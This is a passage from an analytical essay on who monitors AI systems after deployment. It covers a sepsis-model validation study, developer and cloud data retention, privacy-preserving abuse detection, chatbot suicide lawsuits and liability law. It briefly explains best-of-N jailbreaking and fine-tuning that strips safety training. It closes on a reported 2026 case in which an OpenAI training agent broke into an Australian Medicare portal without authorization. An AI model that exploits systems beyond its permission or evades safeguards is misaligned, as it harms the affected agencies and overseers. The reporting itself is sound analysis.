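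Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version in live use on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It beat the old one at every site, with an AUC between 82% and 92%, against 65% to 84%. Epic's own tests had given 83% to 86%, so this time the company's figures were a fair guide to the overall accuracy. They were a much poorer guide to what any one hospital should expect:

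| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Score at which the alarm catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check for each case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, its alarm would have caught well under 60% of its cases, and nobody looking at Emory's results would have known. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting patients who arrive with sepsis than patients who develop it during a long stay. That would help explain why it did worst at the two sites made up only of large referral hospitals.

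Some of the differences have little to do with the model. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, so the researchers had to leave them out. At Emory, the figure was about 10%. The alarm's usefulness therefore depends partly on how quickly the hospital's laboratory works, which Epic can't fix and may not know.

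An average can hide a much worse failure than these. Suppose an alarm misses 30% of sepsis cases at nine hospitals and 70% at a tenth, and each hospital has the same number of cases. The maker's overall figure would be 34%, which might look like ordinary variation. Combining the hospitals' reports would have revealed the Therac-25's danger, but here it would hide the problem. The maker would have to keep each hospital's results separate, or the tenth hospital would have to check for itself.

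Training the model locally probably makes it more accurate, but hospitals then run slightly different models, so one hospital's test is a weaker guide to how well the alarm works at another. Wong and colleagues advise each health system to evaluate the model on its own patients. All four of their sites had trained it locally, so they couldn't determine how it performs without local training. They also didn't test whether it saves lives.

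### Whether hospitals can do the checking

In *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% got models from the company that supplied their electronic records, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models were more likely to have done these tests. These shares may have risen since 2023, and a hospital can report having tested a model after a single test before launch. But the pattern is worrying because poor, independent hospitals are more likely to depend on models that others built and tested elsewhere.

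Even with enough money, a small hospital may have too few sepsis cases to judge its alarm. If it has 50 cases a year and the alarm catches 30, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. The hospital would need several years of data to find out whether the alarm was good or bad, and by then Epic might have replaced the model. Michigan had 1,345 cases in four months, enough to estimate the same rate to within about three percentage points.

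The alarm can also distort the records a hospital would use to check it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having suspected sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the records may show a case that the model correctly predicted. If the alarm stays silent and the doctor never suspects sepsis, the case may not appear in the records. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, which is reassuring. Still, a hospital that only counted the alarm's successes could overestimate how well it works.

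Even a published failure doesn't make every hospital switch. Epic told Wong and colleagues that by August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Some may have tested the original and found it worked well enough for their patients. Others may lack the staff to train and check a replacement.

Official guidance hasn't settled who should do this work. The maker of an AI device can get planned updates approved in advance under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, if it explains how it will develop and test them. That covers changes the maker plans, but performance can also decline because a hospital's patients or habits have changed. In September 2025 the FDA requested public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and how to detect and respond to a decline.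 The request imposed no new duties on makers or hospitals.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in the same month. It advises hospitals to monitor their AI tools after adopting them and to share reports of safety problems confidentially. The guidance gives hospitals most of the local work, which makes sense because they control how their staff use the tools. The surgical robot's maker had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon for the same reason. But a hospital with 50 cases a year would still lack the statistician and the number of cases it needs to monitor a tool well.

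For a hospital like that, the maker could do much of the calculation. Epic's records software already holds the scores, the laboratory results and what happened to each patient, so Epic could build in a monthly test that compares the hospital's results with those of similar hospitals. The hospital would need to share only counts, not patients' files. Someone on its staff would still have to read a sample of charts, including some from patients who never set off the alarm, because the software can't count cases that nobody recorded.

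## Models reached through an API, a cloud company or a download

Epic's software already holds its hospitals' records, but a language model's developer may hold all of its customers' conversations with the model or none, depending on how it supplies the model.

The software firm behind the benefits assistant could get the same model in four ways. It could send residents' questions to the developer's API, a connection through which one program sends requests to another, and let the developer keep logs. It could use the same API with zero data retention, a contract term under which the company running the model doesn't store prompts and outputs after answering. It could rent the model from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, the firm could download them and run the model on its own computers.

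Residents would see the same chat window in each case, but the companies that could see what they typed would differ. In this table, "deployer" covers both the firm and the city.

| | Developer's API, logs kept | Developer's API, zero retention | Cloud company's service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see prompts and outputs | Deployer and developer | Deployer; the developer's software while it answers | Deployer and cloud company; sometimes the developer | Deployer |
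| Who can see tool use | Deployer; developer sees what passes through the API | Deployer; the developer's software while it answers | Deployer; cloud company sees what passes through its service | Deployer |
| Who can learn what happened afterwards | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Who can block an account | Developer | Developer | Cloud company; sometimes the developer | Nobody outside the deployer |
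| Who can change the model | Developer | Developer | Developer, through the cloud company | Deployer |
| Who can warn the people affected | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

Tools are programs that the model can operate, such as a calendar or a case file. The model needs a tool's result to continue, so commands and results usually pass through whichever company runs the model. That company might see a command to send a letter and a reply confirming it, but it can't tell whether the letter arrived. The city is the one that can find out that a resident lost her rent support, however the firm gets the model.

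### What the companies keep

By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, which can include prompts, answers and the results of its automated filters. It can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company normally deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, with similar exceptions.

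Zero data retention has exceptions too. OpenAI must approve each customer for it, and approved customers become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, because American law requires it to report them. It can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for a particular model, after written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. Its staff may then read whatever the filters flag. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, even if the customer has zero retention.

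Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has required 30 days of storage for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these models, the newest being Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Some organisations have a temporary exemption for their own internal applications.

With a cloud company, it is harder to predict who gets the data. When Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where staff might review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) points out that with every earlier model, data had stayed inside Amazon's systems. Amazon has since reversed the change. Under the current version of *Data retention*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, Amazon stores the conversations itself, carries out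 the human review that Anthropic requires, and doesn't share the content with Anthropic. A customer that chose Bedrock in June and hasn't reread the terms could easily be wrong about who can see its data.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud, Azure, and doesn't make customers' prompts available to OpenAI. For Claude on Azure, however, Microsoft says that Anthropic runs the model and is the data processor, the privacy-law term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. Google Cloud offers one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages.

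| Service | What the operator normally keeps | Does the model's developer get it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Abuse logs, up to 30 days | Yes |
| Anthropic's API | Inputs and outputs, up to 30 days | Yes |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Flagged samples, for human review | No |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | No |
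| Claude Fable 5.2 on Google Cloud, managed by Google | All traffic, for 30 days | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 on Azure | All traffic, for 30 days | Yes, at least what its filters flag |

Where the developer receives none of the conversations, the cloud company is another intermediary. If Amazon's reviewers noticed Claude failing in a new way, they could tell Anthropic only by describing the problem without passing on the conversations.

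The cloud company also controls the customer's account. Microsoft can slow or suspend a customer's service if its automated review finds severe or repeated abuse. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may email a customer to ask about suspicious use, and can suspend one that doesn't reply. If the software firm's account still lists an old email address that nobody checks, every city the firm serves could lose the assistant.

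### What central monitoring finds

Developers keep these logs mainly to catch people who misuse their models, and some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. Suppose a filter checks each request separately and catches 99% of these variations. If its mistakes are independent, someone who tries 300 variations has about a 95% chance of getting at least one past it. A system that kept a record of the first dozen attempts could block the account.

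Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, closed the group's accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

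These cases are good evidence for pooling. No single victim could have seen the whole campaign, and Anthropic was able to warn people who weren't its customers, presumably because the attackers' instructions identified the targets. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish, so they can't show how much its monitoring misses.

They are also of little use for finding mistakes. A wrong deadline doesn't look like abuse, so the developer may store the conversation for 30 days and delete it without anyone reading it. By the time the resident receives a refusal and complains, the developer's copy may be gone. A deployer that may need to reconstruct an old answer should therefore keep its own records.

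Outsiders have few ways to judge how well central monitoring works. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed, using 100 indicators, including new ones on monitoring and usage data. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed especially little about how people used their main models after release and what effects this had.

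The drop from 58 is a rough comparison, since both the indicators and the list of companies had changed, but some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share. The index also measures what companies publish about their models, which may not reflect how well they monitor them. On the indicator for data retention and deletion, OpenAI had disclosed enough and Anthropic had not, although Anthropic's terms in late 2026 are quite detailed.

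### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen 1,000 applications for 20 jobs. The model rejects 900 people, and the employer interviews the other 100. A developer with full logs can read every application and score. It might notice that the model marks people down for career gaps, but it can't tell whether those people could have done the job.

The employer can watch how its 20 new workers perform, but that doesn't show whether the people it turned away were suitable. To find out, it could interview 30 of those 900 people, chosen at random. If six were good enough to hire, the best estimate would be that the model had rejected about 180 suitable people, though with such a small sample the true figure could plausibly be from about 90 to more than 300. Only the employer can do this test, since the developer can't invite anyone to an interview.

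An easier test for the developer is to invent pairs of applications that are identical except for the career gap, or for a name that suggests the applicant's sex or ethnic background, and compare their scores. This requires no real applicants or access to anyone's logs. If the model penalises the gap, the developer can tell every customer that screens applications. Each employer would then have to find out whether the penalty was excluding good people from its own jobs.

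Transcripts can also make a system look worse than it is. The developer might see the model recommend rejecting a job applicant without knowing that a recruiter overruled it, or see a question about a fatal dose without knowing that it came from a nurse trying to prevent one. The deployer knows who was asking and why, so it can often interpret a worrying conversation better than the developer can, even when the developer is better placed to find it.

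A log may not show the developer which user is involved, because all the residents' questions arrive through the software firm's account. Anthropic suggests, but doesn't require, that deployers attach an ID to each user's requests. It asks them to hash the ID first, scrambling it so that Anthropic can see which requests came from the same person without knowing who she is. Anthropic can then tell the firm which user seems to be breaking the rules, and the firm can warn or suspend that person instead of losing service for everyone. Anthropic still can't use the ID to write to a user who has been harmed.

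### Why a deployer might keep the developer out

A woman applying for rent support might tell the benefits assistant that she is ill, that she has lost her job and that her husband hits her. She chose to tell the city, but she has no contract with the model's developer and has probably never heard of it, so it would be hard to argue that she agreed to let the developer's staff read her messages. Restricting staff to flagged conversations doesn't fully solve this, because messages about violence, drugs or suicide are probably more likely than most to set off a filter, so staff could end up reading the conversations people most wanted to keep private.

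Professional confidentiality makes the objection stronger. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes what more than 100 organisations told the company about its storage rule. Many of them handle privileged legal material, confidential financial information or drug safety reports, all under strict rules about who may see them. They wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff, already trained and cleared for the work. If another company held their data, they would also have to notify all their customers and rewrite contracts.

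Storing logs also creates risks even when reviewers mean well. A developer that keeps logs for thousands of businesses becomes a target for thieves, and one break-in could expose all of those businesses. A court can order the developer to hand over what it has, and a legal order can override a promise to delete everything after 30 days.

Customers also have commercial reasons to keep their prompts from the developer, since prompts can contain source code and business plans, and the developer may sell competing products. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* relays a report that Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 in June while its lawyers studied the storage rule. InfoQ (2026) quotes a single anonymous post by a consultant who says a client, a big Dutch bank, doesn't allow Claude on Azure because flagged content can go to Anthropic.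 When Bedrock still sent data to Anthropic, Securosis objected that buying through Amazon was much the same as buying directly from Anthropic, with fewer features.

A developer's access to conversations may not help the people in them. If the monitoring software looks only for hackers and fraudsters, the woman applying for rent support gives up some privacy and still gets the wrong deadline. A developer that wants access to her conversation for safety reasons should be able to explain which failures affecting her it will look for.

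These are strong reasons to keep the developer's staff from reading ordinary conversations. They are weaker reasons to oppose automated checks that reveal very little to anyone, and much recent work has gone into building such checks.

### Monitoring without reading the conversations

One approach is to screen each conversation as it happens and keep nothing. Microsoft's automated review of OpenAI's models works this way, though it stores some flagged material for human reviewers. Customers who meet extra conditions can have the storage and human review switched off, but Microsoft warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately. Screening each exchange separately also does not solve the problem of the 300 variations.

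OpenAI's answer is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of the problem. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation with OpenAI to appeal.

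Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic runs detection over a rolling window of traffic, and alerts go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of an association of large financial institutions helped define who would hold the data and the keys, and when, if ever, a person could look at the data.

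Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when a thief has stolen an employee's password, because the customer can check with the employee and cancel the password. It works badly when the customer itself is doing something wrong or is too busy to read its alerts. OpenAI's signal gives OpenAI a reason to act in such cases, but its staff would be deciding whether to suspend a business based on little more than a label.

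Both companies also want to detect models that misbehave when no user intends harm. OpenAI mentions a system that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. That is closer to the failures a deployer worries about, but it still wouldn't include a wrong deadline. The same method could probably be extended to catch such errors. Software in the firm's own storage could compare every deadline the assistant gives with the city's rules and send the developer only a count.

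A developer can detect some faults from complaint counts alone, without reading what residents wrote. Suppose 40 cities use the assistant, each with 1,000 conversations a week, and residents complain about a wrong deadline in two of every 10,000 conversations. After the developer updates the model, complaints rise to 20 in 10,000. Each city now gets about two complaints a week, which would happen by chance about once a year even without the fault. Across all 40 cities, weekly complaints rise from about eight to about 80, which is too large an increase to plausibly be chance.

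But the cities would have to count the same thing and record which version of the model gave each answer. A city that makes complaining hard would look safer than one that makes it easy. Small counts can also identify people. If a village reports one wrong answer about a benefit for widows, the neighbours may be able to guess who received it. The firm could avoid this by combining the counts from smaller places before it reports them.

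The developer also can't learn from a count what went wrong, so somebody has to send an example. The caseworker who finds the fault could recreate the question with an invented resident, check that the assistant still gets the deadline wrong, and send the developer that conversation with the date and the model version. This protects the real resident and gives the developer something it can test. The report needs to be this detailed because developers may be unable to reproduce a fault without such information, as AECL was with the Therac-25 overdoses.

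Relying on such reports alone would be unwise, because they depend on a busy person noticing the fault and knowing where to report it. Counting, screening and reporting catch different failures, so a developer that gives up access to conversations would probably need all three. If the developer no longer runs the model, all three would require the deployer's cooperation.

### Fine-tuned models and downloaded weights

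A deployer that fine-tunes a model may create faults that the model's developer has never seen. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews experiments in which fine-tuning cheaply removed a model's safety training while leaving most of its abilities intact. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, as it did in one cited study that trained both downloadable models and models behind an API on common, harmless data. In the benefits case, the software firm might train the assistant on thousands of friendly, confident letters and find that it no longer responds "I don't know" when it lacks the information to give a deadline.

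If the firm fine-tunes through an API, the developer still runs the modified model and can see or control some of what happens. OpenAI's fine-tuning service isn't eligible for zero retention, and OpenAI keeps the stored data until somebody deletes it. A firm with a zero-retention contract could leave a file of real residents' letters on OpenAI's servers without realising it. Microsoft tests fine-tuned models for harmful responses before release and records only whether each one is fit to deploy. This reveals very little about the customer, but a model that invents deadlines could pass the test.

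With downloaded weights, the developer can't see any of this. It can't block the firm, install a correction or even know that the firm has a copy. On Bedrock, Amazon stores flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models, but the rule exempts OpenAI's open-weight models. If it covered them, a customer who disliked the rule could download the model and run it elsewhere.

If the developer discovers that the original model invents deadlines when a document is long, it can still describe the fault, release a test that anyone can run, and offer a corrected version. But the firm can't just swap in the new weights, because it fine-tuned the old ones. It would have to repeat the fine-tuning and check the result. It may reasonably decide to keep the old version and work around the fault. Other people may also have made further copies of that version.

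Only the firm, or someone with access to its version, can find out whether the fault survived the firm's changes. A warning about the original model might not apply to the modified one, which could also be unsafe even if tests of the original found no problems. Keeping an unmodified copy for comparison, as Hacker and Holweg suggest, would help the firm check for both possibilities. Williams and colleagues point out that a modifier with the full weights may be better able to find and fix a problem than one that works through an API, because it can examine the whole model. But the modifier may still know little about how the developer trained the model, and it needs the skill to inspect the weights to benefit from having them.

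So many companies and individuals modify models that the developer can't reasonably watch them all. Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where people share them, and many of these seem to be modified versions of others. Some modifiers are large companies, and some are individuals who may have lost interest by the time anyone reports a fault. Williams and colleagues nevertheless found surprisingly few verified cases of real harm traceable to a modification. This could mean that such harm is rare, or that after an incident nobody checks whether the model had been modified.

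Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both developers and modifiers, and rules requiring the original developers to reduce the risks of modification. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order seems sensible for dangers such as help with weapons, which the developer can foresee and test for before release. It is less suited to the invented deadlines, because the developer doesn't know the city's rules and will never see the answers. The firm that changed the model has to watch for such errors. In Europe, a large enough change can also give that firm a provider's legal duties.

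A developer that publishes weights should therefore make its warnings easy to find, since it can't send them to people it doesn't know. Developers of open models vary widely in how much they disclose. In the transparency index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. The scores cover many subjects besides known faults, but a firm that downloads a model from a company that publishes little should still expect to have to find most of the faults itself.

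## Chatbots run by the company that built them

A company that builds a model and offers it to the public in its own app is both developer and deployer, so it has no intermediary to rely on. Unlike a developer that publishes weights, it can see what people do with its model, because it has their conversations and account details. It can also change the model or close an account. Lawsuits against such companies are more about what the company should have done about a danger than about who could have seen it.

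### Garcia and the duty that came with the app

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The following is her account, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage of the case. Sewell was 14 when he downloaded the company's app, Character.AI, in April 2023. The app lets people chat with invented characters and was then rated suitable for children of 12. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes sexually, and also to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He left the basketball team, and his schoolwork got worse. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few messages with his favourite character and killed himself moments afterwards.

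His parents had sent him to a human therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. Like the doctors in the drug cases, the therapist had the training and knew the patient, but only the company could see his conversations with the app. The therapist had never heard about the app and blamed social media.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. Character Technologies had argued that it owed Sewell no duty. Florida law generally holds no one responsible for another person's suicide, except those who take custody of that person, such as a hospital. Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had physical custody of her son. But Florida also has a broader rule that people whose activities create a foreseeable risk they are in a position to control must reduce it or see that others take precautions. Garcia alleged that the defendants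 knew the risks when they released the app, and Conway held that this was enough to allege a duty.

On this reasoning, the duty begins when the company releases the app. It applies even if no employee read Sewell's messages, so the company couldn't have avoided it by not reading them. Conway didn't have to decide which precautions would have been sufficient.

The defendants also challenged the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia hadn't alleged that she monitored her son's technology or usually read software warnings. Conway knew of no authority requiring a complaint to allege either. Garcia had alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. She would have had to prove this at trial, because in Florida a person who ignores a warning label can't win a claim that the label was inadequate.

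That claim was about a general warning to parents, which a company can write without monitoring anyone. Garcia's lawyers also complained that the app had few, if any, ways to tell an adult how often a child was using it or what he was discussing, according to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026). An alert about a particular child is much more useful to his parents than a general warning, but it is also much more intrusive and requires the company to monitor his conversations.

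Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the missing age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. She also declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

### Google as component maker and helper

Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They then left to start their own company. In August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal to license its model to Google, which rehired both men.

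Garcia argued that Google was liable under the component parts rule because it had made a part of Character.AI and helped integrate it. Conway wrote that using technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, wouldn't be enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google employees had invented and first built the underlying model at the company, and that Google had contributed intellectual property. Google's cloud business had also supplied specialised chips, and according to the complaint, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without them.

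The allegation about the model seems much stronger than the one about the chips. Every large chatbot needs a data centre, and renting one out doesn't normally give the owner a say in whether the app checks its users' ages.

Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, not just carelessness. Google employees had studied the danger that people would read too much meaning into LaMDA's words, and Conway thought one could infer from this that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. She also accepted that Google might have given substantial help, because it had adapted its cloud services to the company's needs.

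The inference about knowledge is somewhat weak, since a developer can know one model's weaknesses without knowing that another company's later product shares them. It also treats a developer's safety research as evidence against the developer, which adds to the worry that liability discourages companies from doing such research. Futurism reported that Google told Reuters it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it.

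The case never reached a jury. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases. The court then dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Conway's order shows that claims like these can survive an early challenge, but it contains no finding that anyone was at fault, and other judges don't have to follow it.

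### Raine and the 377 flagged messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court that August. Garcia's complaint was mostly about design, but the Raines' also described what OpenAI's monitoring had detected.

The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, with 181 scoring above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The software allegedly recognised injuries in photographs that he uploaded in March and on 4 April. On the day he died, he sent a picture of what he had prepared, and it scored 0% for self-harm risk. The Raines also say that when Adam wrote about leaving something out so that his family would find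 it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it out. According to them, no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, pointing out that its terms barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent and barred everyone from getting around its safeguards. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

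That last figure could help either side. It suggests that the safeguard worked as OpenAI had designed it to, but also that the software repeatedly detected the danger while the referrals weren't working. A doctor who had given a patient the same referral 100 times would be expected to try something else.

If no employee saw Adam's scores, though, it would be hard to show the actual knowledge that Garcia needed for her aiding claim against Google. For negligence, a court can ask what OpenAI should have known, and a company that pays for software to find suicidal messages will struggle to argue that it couldn't have known what the software found. The picture that scored zero also shows the weakness of judging each message separately, because anyone who had read the previous month's messages would have understood the picture.

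Similar suits have followed, and by 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in the court where the Raines had filed theirs, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. The Raines' figures should be read as allegations.

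### What a company should do when it sees a danger

California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar issue involving therapists in Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient is a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning the person or calling the police. Justice Clark, dissenting, feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that therapists would report far too many of them.

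Two years later, in Bellah v. Greenson, a California appeal court refused to extend the duty to warn to cases where a patient might kill herself. The psychiatrist didn't have to tell her parents about the risk, though he could still be liable for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent her suicide. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that church counsellors who weren't therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional.

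OpenAI's argument would be weak if it compared itself to the church. It never claimed that ChatGPT was a therapist, but it designed and sold the product, whereas the pastors hadn't designed and sold a product that the man was using. A company that offers a character calling itself a licensed therapist has even less of an excuse.

The law gives companies only rough guidance. A company could interrupt the conversation, restrict the account, alert someone the user knows or tell the authorities. How sure it needs to be before it acts depends mostly on how much damage a mistake would do.

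False alarms would be very common. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1,500 people in a million. A filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only about 12% of its alarms would be right. Epic's first sepsis alarm was right about as often at Michigan. But a false suicide alarm could do more harm than a false sepsis alarm, which takes up some of a nurse's time, because it could send the police to the home of someone who was writing a novel.

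Interrupting a conversation does little harm even when the filter is wrong, since a novelist flagged by mistake can ignore the helpline number and carry on. A company can therefore interrupt on fairly weak evidence, and it should do more than add a phone number to the reply. The chatbot can drop the character it was playing, refuse to discuss methods of self-harm, and encourage the user to tell somebody.

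Restricting the account is harder to get right. It stops the chatbot from making things worse, but it may also cut a lonely person off from the only place where he was talking about his problems, and he can move to another chatbot that has no record of him. Turning off role play or the memory of earlier chats might be better than a ban.

A ban can also leave the company with less information. OpenAI banned a user for breaking its rules on violence months before that user became the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI disclosed that the suspect had opened a second account, which its system for spotting returning offenders had missed. It found the account only after the suspect's name became public, and then told the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not reporting the first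 account, according to ai-blogpost's *OpenAI's Altman Apologizes for Delayed Reporting of Troubling ChatGPT Activity* (2026). If a company thinks someone is dangerous enough to ban, it should at least have a person consider whether anybody else needs to know.

Alerting a parent or friend reveals something the user chose not to tell them. This could be dangerous for a girl whose father hits her. Clark's objection applies here too, because teenagers who know the app reports to their parents may stop writing honestly in it, and the company would see fewer warning signs. Letting users choose a contact in advance is one way to address this. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify the parent of a teenager with a linked account after trained staff review the conversation, but these controls only help families who have set them up.

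Telling the authorities is the most drastic step, since a police visit can endanger someone in crisis. In August 2025, OpenAI's policy was to refer imminent threats against other people to the police but, to protect users' privacy, not cases of self-harm. California's courts had made much the same distinction in Tarasoff and Bellah.

The objections are strongest when the evidence is one ambiguous message from an adult, and much weaker if the Raines' figures are right. Someone who sets off a filter with a bad joke rarely does it 20 times a week. A novelist might, but a trained reader could tell the difference in a few minutes. It is hard to see what privacy interest would justify having no one look at the conversations of a 16-year-old who had sent photographs of his injuries. After that, contacting his parents would seem reasonable unless the conversations suggested that the parents were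 the danger.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In the chatbot cases, the company's filters were at least running. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and nobody at OpenAI noticed for weeks.

OpenAI, not a customer, was operating the agent. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the incident as part of internal training and evaluation. The agent was using an unreleased model without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a portal that the agency Services Australia runs for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. There it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

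Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages that the government gave to parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
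| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

OpenAI missed the breach for the first 54 days because it didn't check logs it already had. It found the breach only through a later review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which it started after its agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face. Ordinary monitoring of released products wouldn't have covered this model, so a developer that lets an agent reach the internet during training needs to monitor it then as well.

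OpenAI's failure to warn over the next 29 days is harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He accepted that it should have told those affected much sooner, and said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The warning would have gone to a security team, so there was little risk of the panic that can make waiting sensible. The hole in the server was still there when that team checked in September, and anyone else could have found it in the meantime.

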